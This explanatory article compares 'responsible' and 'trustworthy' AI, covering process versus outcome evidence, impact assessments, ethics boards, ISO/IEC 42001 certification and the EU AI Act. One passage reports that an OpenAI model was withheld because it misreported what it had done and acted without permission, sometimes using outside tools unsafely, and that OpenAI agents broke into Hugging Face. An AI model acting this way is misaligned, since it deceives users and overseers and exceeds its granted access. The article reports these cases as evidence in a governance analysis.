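# Responsible AI and trustworthy AI: internal process compared with independently verified outcomes

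## What "responsible AI" and "trustworthy AI" mean

Responsible AI and trustworthy AI both refer to the effort to build and use artificial intelligence (AI) without harming the people it affects. Many companies and governments use the terms interchangeably. Writers who separate them often use "responsible" for an organisation's conduct and "trustworthy" for the resulting system, though several define them differently. The distinction matters to buyers, regulators, board members and others who judge claims about AI systems, because a claim about conduct and a claim about results need different evidence.

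Amsterdam's city government, for example, tried out an algorithm that estimates the risk that a home is an illegal holiday rental, and described it in a public register. In the April 2024 version of the entry, the city reported that it had studied how complex the model could become before it fitted its training data too closely, and that it had written instructions to keep employees from relying on the algorithm too much. These are claims about process. A claim about outcome would be that, of every 100 homes inspectors visited because the algorithm rated them high-risk, 85 were illegal rentals, and no ethnic group received more than its share of the mistaken visits. (The 85 is made up. The city gave no accuracy figure.) The claims about process could be true even if the claim about outcome was false.

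### Process against outcome

In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) use "responsible AI" for what an organisation does internally and "trustworthy AI" for real-world effects that outsiders can verify. To be trustworthy by their definition, a system has to produce safe, reliable, fair and beneficial results for the people it affects, in different settings and over time, and outsiders have to be able to confirm that it does. They use the distinction to explain why careful firms struggle to prove their care to buyers, and to argue for independent certification. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, has a stake in that conclusion. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Catherine Feldman*, the Council's founder, who is also one of the paper's seventeen authors, leads an effort to develop certifications for trustworthy AI. That is no reason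 to reject the definition, but the definition already includes independent checking.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a car. People can trust a car if its manufacturer follows the best practices for safety, but they can't just take the dealer's word that it did. They rely on safety standards, tests, and certificates issued only to cars that pass the tests. After the sale, somebody tracks incidents until the model is retired.

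The car analogy is a good one, but it involves more than two kinds of evidence. A crash test takes place in a laboratory before anyone buys the car, so it is not evidence about the factory's procedures or about what happens to drivers on the road. The dealer's word is doubtful for a separate reason, which is that the dealer wants to sell the car. It would be just as doubtful if the dealer talked about road accidents instead of the factory.

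Papakonstantinou and colleagues base their case that process evidence is weak on the work of the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, whose 2024 article on transparency used the Amsterdam entry as an example. Buijsman objects that readers of such an entry learn which steps the developers took but "not what the outcome is of these steps". The city's paragraph on performance would fit an algorithm with 60 per cent accuracy as well as one with 99 per cent. The city also named a method, SHAP, that calculates which features of a case raised or lowered its risk score, so that employees could understand the result. Researchers have found that SHAP only marginally improves people's ability to predict a model's outputs or to decide correctly. The city named a software toolkit for bias but did not say which of several conflicting measures of fairness it would apply. Developers cannot reliably predict how a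 machine-learning system will behave from the steps they took to build it, so the reader has to trust that they looked at the results and found them acceptable.

Buijsman does not conclude that process is unimportant, and *Closing the AI Trust Gap* takes over only half of the argument. The 2024 article also criticises approaches that report nothing beyond an algorithm's accuracy and fairness. Those figures leave out the employees who may overrule the algorithm. They also leave out whether the people concerned got a hearing, which research on courts and other authorities has found to matter to them apart from the result. Buijsman would have an organisation publish five things:

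- the values it considered in designing the whole decision procedure, staff included
- what it took each value to mean
- the measurable requirements it derived from each
- how the system scored on those requirements, and how consistently over time
- which values conflicted, and how it chose between them

Buijsman regards this proposal as outcome-based because everything in it leads to the scores. But the scores can cover the procedure as well as the algorithm's output, for example how many mistaken fraud accusations the organisation corrected.

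### Rival definitions

The European Union used the term "trustworthy AI" before the 2026 paper did, and its use is much better known. In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission presented guidelines for trustworthy AI. According to the Commission's summary, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), such AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and should meet seven requirements. People should be able to oversee the system and make their own informed decisions. The system should be secure and reliable, handle personal data with care, be open about how it works, and treat people without unfair bias. It should also benefit society and the environment, and somebody should be accountable for its results. Some of these requirements concern outcomes, such as the statement that AI systems "should benefit all human beings". The accountability requirement also includes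 auditability.

The guidelines came with a self-assessment tool, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), in which an organisation answers questions about its own system. Some questions concern the system itself, such as whether users might come to rely on it too much, but many others begin "Did you put in place". On discrimination, the group asks whether the system might disadvantage people by sex, race, age and so on, and then whether the organisation has processes to test for this and correct it. It does not ask there what the tests found. Organisations may pick the elements that suit them, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Inside Global Tech's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that companies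 did not yet have a formal scheme for signalling that they followed the list. The list's online version was not built for that purpose either. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* tells users that their results are "solely meant to help you identify the areas of improvement". Papakonstantinou and colleagues write that their own understanding of trustworthy AI broadly aligns with the European guidelines, which seems true of the guidelines' aims but not of the checklist.

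Standards bodies come closer to the 2026 usage because they make checking part of what "trustworthy" means. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (Lupo, Vo and Locke, 2026) attributes to the international standards organisations ISO and IEC a definition of trustworthiness as "a validated and verified claim of responsible use of AI technology". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes in its framework for managing AI risk a cycle of testing, evaluation, verification and validation that is meant to continue after release. In the wording that Lupo and colleagues give, though, the claim being verified is still about responsible use. On that reading, trustworthy AI is responsible AI that has been checked, and the check does not have to measure outcomes.

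Other scholars associate outside checking with "responsible" rather than "trustworthy" AI. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) define a responsible AI system as one that "ensures auditability and accountability during its design, development and use", in line with the rules of the field that uses it. They treat trustworthy AI as the wider paradigm, which adds technical requirements such as explainability and robustness. Like the 2026 paper, they warn against treating the terms as synonyms, but they place what an outsider can audit under "responsible". Theo Lynn of Dublin City University draws a different distinction in TrustLAB's *Is it time for a unified approach to trust and AI?*, assigning ethics and governance to responsible AI and technical reliability and security to trustworthy AI.

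Commercial usage is also inconsistent. The privacy company TrustArc sells a "Responsible AI Certification", which it advertises in *Responsible AI* as third-party certification. A company can therefore get an outside check under the name "responsible" and fill in a self-assessment under the name "trustworthy", so a buyer cannot tell from either word who did the checking.

### Trust and trustworthiness

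Part of the confusion comes from a third term, trust, which is an attitude a person has, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing they might trust. Lynn, following work in organisational psychology, describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability because one expects good intentions or behaviour, and notes that the European guidelines never define it. People may trust an untrustworthy system or distrust a trustworthy one. In 2025, 59 per cent of the US public told the Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. That figure measures trust, and the systems might deserve more confidence or less.

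People's attitudes to a system can change even when its outcomes don't, so a survey of how they feel about it is poor evidence of what it does to them. In an experiment that Buijsman recounts, Lee and colleagues (2019) had groups of people divide goods with the help of an algorithm. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make participants think it fairer, but letting them discuss and try out other divisions did, even though 80 per cent of the groups then left the division unchanged. Participants may have valued having a say. Buijsman allows that they may instead have found, by trying alternatives, that the division was already the best available.

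Several critics object to calling AI trustworthy at all. Joanna Bryson argues in *AI & Global Governance* (2018) that trust is a relationship between peers. AI's only possible peers are other software techniques, which do not trust, so strictly speaking nobody can trust AI. She adds that nobody should need to, because engineers can establish how likely a system is to do its task and the law can hold the people behind it to account. Bryson wants firms to log what code they wrote, when, why and by whom, to test before release and monitor afterwards, and to be liable for damage unless they can prove such diligence. Much of that proof is process evidence, which matters in her scheme because prosecutors and regulators can demand it and a firm that cannot produce it is liable.

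AlgorithmWatch and Swiss researchers rejected the label "trustworthy AI" in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, their comment on the draft European guidelines. A few years later, in *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI*, Lynch (2022) interviewed two specialists who also disliked the label. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates said that asking users to trust AI misleads them because it does not work all the time. He suggested that a passenger offered "trustworthy aviation" a century ago would have had reason to worry. The ethicist Cansu Canca thought the phrase drew attention to how users feel and away from the hard work of building ethics into development. Both preferred "responsible AI", with reservations, as shorthand for people and institutions developing and using AI responsibly.

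In 2022 Canca said that trust was "really the outcome of what we want to do", and that the focus should therefore be on the system. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), of which she is the second author, again treats trust as an outcome but concludes that somebody must verify what the system does in the world. The two positions can be reconciled because she had objected to aiming at trust, while the later paper mostly calls for evidence of trustworthiness, which a firm cannot supply by making users feel better. The paper sometimes blurs the distinction between trust and trustworthiness, for instance when it calls trustworthiness a "relational property" that a system earns through repeated interactions.

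### Process, output and outcome evidence

The crash test in the car analogy needs its own category, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues provide one by separating outputs from outcomes. This gives three kinds of evidence, all of which the Amsterdam algorithm can illustrate.

Process evidence concerns what an organisation did, as recorded in its policies, reviews, assessments and sign-offs. The city's instruction to employees is an example. Output evidence concerns how a model or system behaves in tests, such as the share of past cases held back from training that the algorithm classifies correctly. Outcome evidence concerns how a system in use affects people, institutions or the environment, such as the number of residents an inspector visited because of a wrong prediction.

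Good outputs do not guarantee good outcomes, for at least two reasons. First, people may not use the system as its builders expected. Buijsman mentions a pilot of a system for detecting cardiac arrest in emergency calls, in which the operators ignored the system, so its accuracy made no difference to patients. Second, the test may measure the wrong thing. Buijsman describes a simulation by Liu and colleagues (2018) of a lending algorithm that granted loans equally often to two groups, a common standard of fairness. Members of the poorer group received proportionally more loans they could not afford and defaulted more often, and inequality between the groups could grow over time. The simulation shows that an algorithm can pass a fairness test and still leave people worse off, but it cannot establish how often this happens to real borrowers.

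Buijsman classifies model cards, the short documents in which developers report a model's intended uses and test scores, as "outcome-based" transparency. By the definitions above, however, those scores are output evidence. Outcomes usually come to light at the organisation that uses the system (the deployer), and the developer may never see them.

### What is checked and who checks it

Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast internal process with independently verified outcomes, which changes both the kind of evidence and the verifier. The verifier is whoever checks the claim, and can be the firm itself, a party the firm pays, or a party independent of it. Any of the three kinds of evidence can go with any of the three verifiers, which gives nine combinations.

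| | The firm itself | A party the firm pays | An independent party |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Process evidence** | A completed ALTAI questionnaire | A certificate that the firm's procedures meet a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 | A regulator's inspection report on the firm's records and controls |
| **Output evidence** | A model card with the developer's own test scores | A testing company's certificate for a particular AI system | A university's published benchmark results, such as Stanford's HELM Safety |
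| **Outcome evidence** | The firm's own monitoring report on incidents and effects | An evaluation of effects that the firm commissions from consultants or researchers | A public investigator's report on an accident |

Responsible AI, as the 2026 paper uses the term, is in the top left cell, and trustworthy AI is in the bottom right. Each of the usual arguments for preferring trustworthy AI supports only part of the move between them. Buijsman's critique supports moving down a row, from process to outcomes. A careful, independent inspector could confirm that Amsterdam wrote its instructions and trained its employees, and still not know how often the algorithm was wrong. The distrust of the car dealer is a reason to change columns, from internal to independent checks, because even when a firm's own incident report covers real effects on people, the firm decides what goes into it.

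Sellers' wording often obscures which column a check belongs in. In the APA-OTS press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* ("trustworthy AI", 2026), the Austrian venture TRUSTIFAI offers companies independent testing and certification of AI systems. TRUSTIFAI belongs to the certifier TÜV Austria, a research centre and a university, so it is separate from the firms it assesses. But certifiers ordinarily charge those firms, which puts TRUSTIFAI's certificates in the middle column. The term "third-party" is no more precise. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out the British government's plans for a market in such checks, where somebody pays the checker, often the firm under review. A buyer who reads "independently certified" therefore still needs to find out what the certifier examined and who paid.

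The evidence at the bottom right of the table is not always the best. A public investigator's report is about as independent as evidence gets, but it arrives after somebody has been harmed and may cover only one event. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new system onto the market has no outcomes to examine, except perhaps from a pilot, and must rely on the upper two rows. Some questions can only be answered with evidence from the top row. Whether anybody asked the residents of Amsterdam what they thought of the algorithm, for example, is a question about process that no accuracy figure can answer.

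## Judging a company's internal policies, ethics boards and impact assessments

A company that wants to show how carefully it builds AI usually points to a written policy, a review before each release, an ethics board, or an impact assessment, which is a structured document on whom a system may affect and how. These produce process evidence, which the company itself normally verifies. They vary greatly in quality, but an outsider who asks for the right documents has a fair chance of telling which ones work and which are empty.

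### How each instrument works

An AI policy should define which systems it covers, what staff have to do before and after release, and which person is answerable for each step. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to the Canadian government's own departments, is a good model for assigning responsibility. The version in force in April 2024 makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme responsible for assessing the system, testing it for bias and monitoring its results, unless the head of the department names somebody else. A company might give this responsibility to the head of a product line. Whoever holds it should have the authority to delay a launch, and should be an individual because nobody can hold a cross-functional working group to account.

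A company can sincerely adopt a policy that doesn't affect how its developers work. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a startup with about ten people in development and related roles, where Jarvers was also the AI governance officer. The startup already held a certificate for its AI management system. In a workshop, its developers reviewed 14 requirements that the researchers had drawn from the European Union's AI Act. The developers prioritized requirements that helped users or their own work, and regarded those meant for verification as box-ticking. A study of one small company by its own employee can't show how common this is, but it suggests a useful check: asking a developer, rather than the person who wrote the policy, what they last changed because of it.

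In a release review, the development team submits its test results, reviewers compare them with criteria, and somebody decides whether to release the system, release it with conditions, delay it or drop it. The review is effective only if the company set the criteria before the results came in, and if the product's managers cannot overrule a refusal without going to someone more senior and leaving a record. The most informative document is the log of past decisions. If a company has reviewed 200 systems and never refused or delayed one, the review probably doesn't constrain anybody. But teams that expect a refusal may fix or withdraw a system before the reviewers see it, so it also helps to ask about withdrawals and releases with conditions.

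An ethics board gives opinions on hard cases and may include outsiders. Its charter should specify which cases must come to it, what information it can demand, whether its opinions bind management, and who appoints, pays and removes its members. These terms matter more than the members' reputations. A purely advisory board can still be useful if management must respond to its advice in writing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) examines proposals for "algorithm review boards" modelled on the committees that approve medical research. It finds that such boards are rare in practice and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

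For an impact assessment, the team first describes the system's purpose and why it wants to automate the task. It then works out whom the system may affect, how it could harm them, how serious and reversible the harm would be, and what the organisation will do about it. Finally, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk signs the assessment. Microsoft's internal standard, as quoted in *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), places the review of the assessment before development starts. This timing matters because a team that fills in the form after the company has announced a launch date may still make small repairs, but is unlikely to conclude that the company should not launch at all.

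| Instrument | Documents to ask for | Signs that it exists only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | The dated policy and its earlier versions; names of the people answerable; staff numbers and budget; records from a recent project | Duties belong to a committee or to "the business"; developers cannot describe the policy; nobody has ever recorded a breach or an exception |
| **Release review** | Criteria dated before the tests; a log of approvals, conditions, delays and refusals; records of overrides | Reviewers have no power to stop a launch; the log contains no refusals or delays; managers changed the criteria after seeing the results |
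| **Ethics board** | Charter and terms of appointment; list of cases submitted; the board's advice and management's replies | Management chooses which cases the board sees; nobody answers its advice; members learn of launches from the press |
| **Impact assessment** | Every dated version; the evidence behind the answers; the signature; a list of changes that followed | The team finished it after the launch decision; the same text recurs for different systems; nobody changed anything as a result |

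Companies will say some of this is confidential, sometimes with good reason. A buyer can offer to read the documents under a confidentiality agreement, or accept a log with the product names removed. The dates and decisions alone would show whether the reviewers have ever stopped anything.

### Canada's impact assessment in numbers

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment is for government departments, but it is useful to study because the government publishes the questions, the scoring and the completed forms. A department has to complete it for any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client, such as whether to grant a visa.

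The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. A department answers them at the start of a system's design phase and again before the system goes into production, when it publishes the result. Each answer about risk carries points, which add up to a raw impact score of at most 169. Questions about data can contribute 55 of those points, questions about impact 52, and questions about the project, system, algorithm and type of decision the other 62.

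Answers about mitigation earn up to 77 points, which are counted separately. They cover whom the department consulted and what it does about data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The department deducts 15 per cent from its raw score only if it earns at least 80 per cent of those points. The final score, as a share of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25 per cent, Level II to 50, Level III to 75 and Level IV to 100.

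Suppose a department's answers about risk add up to 90 points. Everything then depends on whether it has 61 or 62 points for mitigation:

| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of the 77 available** | 79% | 81% |
| **Deduction from the raw score** | none | 13.5 |
| **Current score** | 90 | 76.5 |
| **Share of the 169 possible** | 53% | 45% |
| **Impact level** | III | II |

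A single "yes" can add the one point that moves the system from high impact to moderate impact, although nobody has measured an effect on anyone and the system itself may not have changed. The rule matters only near the boundaries between levels. A system can drop from Level III to Level II only if its raw score is between about 51 and 59 per cent of the maximum.

The drop reduces the oversight a system must have. Under the directive as it stood in April 2024, a Level III system needed a human to make the final decision, review by at least two experts, and approval from the head of the department. A Level II system could decide without direct human involvement, and it needed only one expert reviewer and no special approval. The government amended the directive in June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*), but the type of expert review and the extent of human involvement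 still depend on the level. The department also picks its own reviewers (Government of Canada, *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*).

A department that doesn't know the answer to a question has to select the option with the lowest score. This is strict for questions about mitigation, where the department gets no credit, but lenient for questions about risk, where a department that hasn't looked into a danger gets a lower risk score than one that looked and found it.

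#### A completed form

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), a federal department, built a prototype AI assistant to help its staff clear a backlog of pay cases more than a year old. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for the assistant uses an older scale, on which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set the maximum at 126 points for risk and 46 for mitigation. The assistant's raw score was 54. Its 38 mitigation points were 83 per cent of those available, so PSPC deducted 15 per cent from the raw score, which lowered it to 46 but left the system at Level II. IRCC (2023), the immigration department, reported a raw score of 52 for one of its systems, with 35 mitigation points and no deduction, which is consistent with the older threshold of 36.8 points for a deduction.

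The individual answers are more informative than the total score. Of PSPC's 54 risk points, 31 came from questions about data, such as whether the system would draw on several sources. Only six came from the five questions about effects on people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests and on the environment. The department expected "little to no impact" on economic interests, although the cases were about people's pay. It expected a moderate impact on health and well-being because its staff would have less tedious work, and this benefit added two points to the risk score.

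Most of the mitigation points were for promises. For example, the department got two points for answering that it would have documented processes to test its data for bias. Judging by the wording of the questions, only three of the 38 points were clearly for things it had already done, which were assigning accountability for the system and agreeing safeguards for shared personal information. It got the deduction even though it had neither planned nor set up a way for clients to challenge a decision. It also got a point for using information in a closed system with no connection to any other, although it had stated earlier in the form that the assistant would interface with other IT systems. Without that point it would have had 37, still just enough for the deduction.

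PSPC reported one measured result. Staff spent on average 22 per cent less time on each case of the first type they tried, which concerned employees temporarily filling a higher post. The time saving earned no points, and it does not show how many of those employees then received the right pay.

The project was still in its design phase, so the department could offer only promises, and the second assessment is supposed to confirm that its answers match the system as built. The tool is meant for determining how many safeguards a planned system needs, so "Level II" should not be cited as a description of how the system affects people. The directive separately requires departments to monitor outcomes. Anyone who receives a score of this kind from a company should ask for the score before mitigations and for evidence that each mitigation exists.

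A form with fixed questions can also miss effects that matter to the people concerned. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared IRCC's published assessment of its system for sorting visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The department emphasised transparency and procedural safeguards, while applicants tried to work out from one another's cases how it reached its decisions. Applicants' experiences also differed greatly depending on where they came from, and many found the waiting and uncertainty a burden in themselves, which the assessment did not adequately cover. The comparison can't establish how common these experiences are, because people who discuss their visas on Reddit may well be those with the most trouble, but it does identify things the department could have asked applicants about.

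### What studies of companies have found

Canada's forms are public, but most company records are not. Most of what outsiders know about practice inside companies comes from researchers who interviewed staff. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 peer-reviewed studies of this kind. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases, and followed citations until they found nothing new, with a cut-off in August 2025. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine have published studies that meet the review's criteria, so they have a stake in both the industry and the research they are judging.

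The review describes fairly encouraging progress. In studies from before about 2022, developers often tested for unfair bias only because one colleague cared or because the press had found a problem. Some companies told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" rather than look for bias. In studies from 2023 onwards, many companies had testing procedures, specialised jobs and steering committees. Some included good documentation in employees' performance targets, and some kept internal databases of failures that users had reported. Most of this evidence compares different people at different companies. But one researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously.

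More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI work too little support compared with building and launching products, and the complaint is as common in recent papers as in early ones. Teams are short of staff, product managers set the deadlines, and leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. More than 120 papers also report a lack of expertise. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A buyer who receives a good fairness score should therefore ask who chose the measure and why.

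Deng and colleagues warn that new roles and committees can turn into what they call symbolic compliance. They cite the precedent of American employers, many of whom responded to anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel procedures that courts accepted as evidence of diligence, even where the underlying practices had not changed.

The evidence, both favorable and unfavorable, has limits. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two were controlled experiments. The number of papers that mention a problem doesn't measure the share of companies that have it. Few of the studies deal with generative AI, and the review calls for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where conditions may be different. The most important limit is that participants described their own work rather than its effects on users.

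### Do the arrangements last?

A policy or board that exists when a buyer signs a contract may be gone a year later. In late March 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, with eight members due to meet four times that year. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting, so nobody found out whether the company would have followed unwelcome advice. Since the council was advisory and Google could end it at will, a careful reader of its terms would not have relied on it much anyway.

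Companies have also disbanded internal ethics and safety teams. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. The team had already shrunk from about 30 members in 2020 to seven. In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both team leaders had just left, and one, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken second place to products.

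These closures are bad signs, but the work can continue after a team closes. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work lasts longer as part of ordinary development than as a parallel activity. Specialists who join a product team may have more influence there than they had in a separate department, but they may also be under more pressure to help the product ship. After a reorganisation, it helps to find out who took over each duty and whether that person can still stop a release.

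The main example on the other side is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The Wall Street Journal got the details from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product that customers would probably have wanted.

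A release review should be able to produce a recorded decision not to release, like this one. Researchers raised concerns based on tests, and the company acted on them before launch and publicly named the failings. Zeff calls it a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

However, the decision was probably a smaller sacrifice than it looks. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026), so it still had new products to sell. The decision also suited the company's public position, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined other industry leaders in calling for slower development (The Irish Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). And because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and announced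 the result itself, outsiders know that one model failed but not how close earlier models came to failing.

A few weeks before, OpenAI had also paused some of its training. It reported that the pause lasted two weeks and came after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. It said it held back certain larger training runs for longer while it drew up stricter safety and security requirements, and restarted one large run on 28 August, once they were in place. Such a record is worth asking any developer for because it gives the reason for the stop, the condition for starting again and the date, although in this case OpenAI set the condition itself and judged that it had met it.

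OpenAI dissolved a prominent safety team in 2024 but withheld a model on safety grounds in 2026, so its organisation chart would have been a poor guide to its later conduct. The power to refuse a release, and recent use of that power, are better evidence of how a company will act than the existence of a safety team.

### What internal evidence can establish

Good internal documents can show that a company meant to look for problems. Staff numbers, budgets and a log of refusals can show that it had the capacity to act on what it found. Named owners and signatures establish who is accountable, which matters most after an accident, when a court or regulator wants to know who accepted the risk and what they knew at the time. For all this evidence, outsiders depend on the company to hand over complete and honest records, unless a third party inspects them, as certifiers do for some procedures.

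As with Amsterdam's register entry, none of this shows how often a system is wrong. To learn whether PSPC's assistant tells staff the right salary for employees in temporary posts, someone would have to compare its advice with what those employees were owed.

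## Judging certificates and legal conformity: when outsiders check the process

A company can pay an outside body to inspect its procedures so that others don't have to rely on the company's word. In AI, the best-known certificate of this kind is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, roles, procedures and records that an organisation uses to run part of its work. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell high-risk AI will need a similar system, but most will be allowed to do the checking themselves.

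### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The company first decides which sites, activities and AI systems the management system covers. It may choose a narrow scope, such as one product line. It then assesses the risks of those AI systems, along with their possible effects on individuals, groups and society, and decides what to do about each risk.

Next, the company compares its decisions with 38 controls in an annex to the standard. They include a channel for staff to raise concerns, checks on data quality, testing, event logs and a plan for telling users about incidents. The company may leave out controls or add its own, but it must justify its choices in a document called the statement of applicability. Before the certifier arrives, the company must audit itself, and its top management must review the system.

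The certifier's audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready for the full audit. In stage 2, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the company does what its documents describe. They might pick three AI systems, for instance, and ask for the impact assessment of each and for proof that somebody acted on it. If they find a serious failure (a "major nonconformity"), the company has to correct it and the certifier has to verify the correction before issuing the certificate. For a minor failure, the certifier can issue the certificate once the company has an acceptable plan to correct it.

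The certificate lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a calendar year for a surveillance visit, which need not cover the whole system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. Lupo and colleagues argue that periodic audits based on documents cannot keep up with AI agents, which use tools on their own, start other agents and behave differently from one run to the next. They would replace the static certificate with a continuous signal calculated from logs and automatic tests, as security teams already do for computer networks. Their objection to annual visits is reasonable, although the standard requires the company to keep monitoring between visits. The evidence for their alternative is weaker, because they rated their framework on a benchmark they had built themselves.

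Private certifiers, not ISO, issue certificates for ISO standards. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, check that the certifiers are competent and impartial. Since 2025, ISO/IEC 42006 has set out what certifiers need in order to audit AI management systems, including staff who understand AI. Certifiers can also issue certificates without accreditation, but then no accreditation body has checked their competence or impartiality. A certifier accredited for information security may not be accredited for AI, so a buyer should look up the exact standard in the accreditation body's register.

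### Certifying a management system and certifying a product

A product certifier checks a product against stated requirements, often by testing it, and names the product model on the certificate. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines the organisation instead. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company whose system was wrong in 40 per cent of cases could hold a valid certificate, provided that it had measured and recorded the errors and accepted them under its own criteria.

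*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) draws on Jakob Mökander's similar distinction between process audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, and technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system can do and how it behaves. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the process side. Mökander found plenty of research on each kind of audit but little exchange between the two, and thought that an effective audit had to link them. Kim and colleagues try to do this by interviewing the people responsible for a system and examining its data, models and test results.

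International rules for certifiers forbid a certified company to put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or to use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. An advertisement for an "ISO 42001-certified chatbot" is therefore misleading even if the company's certificate is real.

Certifying the organisation has an advantage when technology changes quickly, because a company can keep the same testing procedures from one update to the next. A test certificate for one version of a model may be of little use after an update. But the value of certifying the organisation depends on how well staff apply those procedures between auditors' visits. The startup whose developers saw verification requirements as box-ticking already held a certificate for its AI management system.

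### How to read a certificate

Suppose an employer wants to buy software that screens job applications. The vendor, Larkfield Inc., sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with its offer. Larkfield and the entries below are made up.

| Part of the certificate | Entry | What the employer should notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Certified entity** | Larkfield Support Ltd, Dublin | The contract would be with the parent company, Larkfield Inc. |
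| **Activities** | Operation of AI assistants for customer service | The scope leaves out recruitment software, and also leaves out development |
| **Controls** | Statement of applicability, version 3 | The controls are in a separate document, which the employer has to request |
| **Certifier** | A certifier with a national accreditation mark | The employer can check whether the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001 |
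| **Dates** | Issued May 2025, expires May 2028 | The first surveillance visit was due by May 2026, so there should be a report |

The certificate would be irrelevant to the purchase even if every entry on it were accurate. The employer should ask Larkfield for a certificate that covers the development of the screening software, or treat the company as uncertified for this purpose.

If the scope does fit, the statement of applicability is the document to read next. A company that only uses other companies' models may reasonably omit controls on preparing training data. A company that trains its own screening model needs a very good explanation for omitting them, as does one that omits monitoring after release. A company cannot avoid impact assessment altogether by omitting controls, because the main text of the standard requires it, not only the annex. The audit reports are also worth asking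 for, since a list of nonconformities and their corrections shows what the auditors looked at and how the company responded.

### The European Union's route for high-risk AI

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Annex I lists product-safety laws, and AI that serves as a safety component of a product under one of those laws may also be high-risk. For either kind, the provider (usually the developer) has to take these steps:

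1. It sets up a quality management system. The European Commission's *Article 17* page lists 13 things this must include, among them test procedures and how often to carry them out, data management, record-keeping, and a framework that states who is responsible for what.
2. It builds the system to meet the Act's requirements on risk, data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and security, and compiles a technical file to show how it did so.
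3. It carries out a conformity assessment or has an outside body do so.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark, the European sign that a product meets the applicable rules.
5. After sale, it monitors the system in use and reports serious incidents to the authorities. If it substantially modifies the system, it needs a new assessment.

Who does the assessment in step 3 depends on the system. The European Union calls the outside assessors "notified bodies". The table combines the rules on the European Commission's *Article 43* page with the application dates in European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

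| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| **Biometrics** (Annex III) | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses, if it fully applied official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| **The other seven areas in Annex III**, such as hiring and education | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
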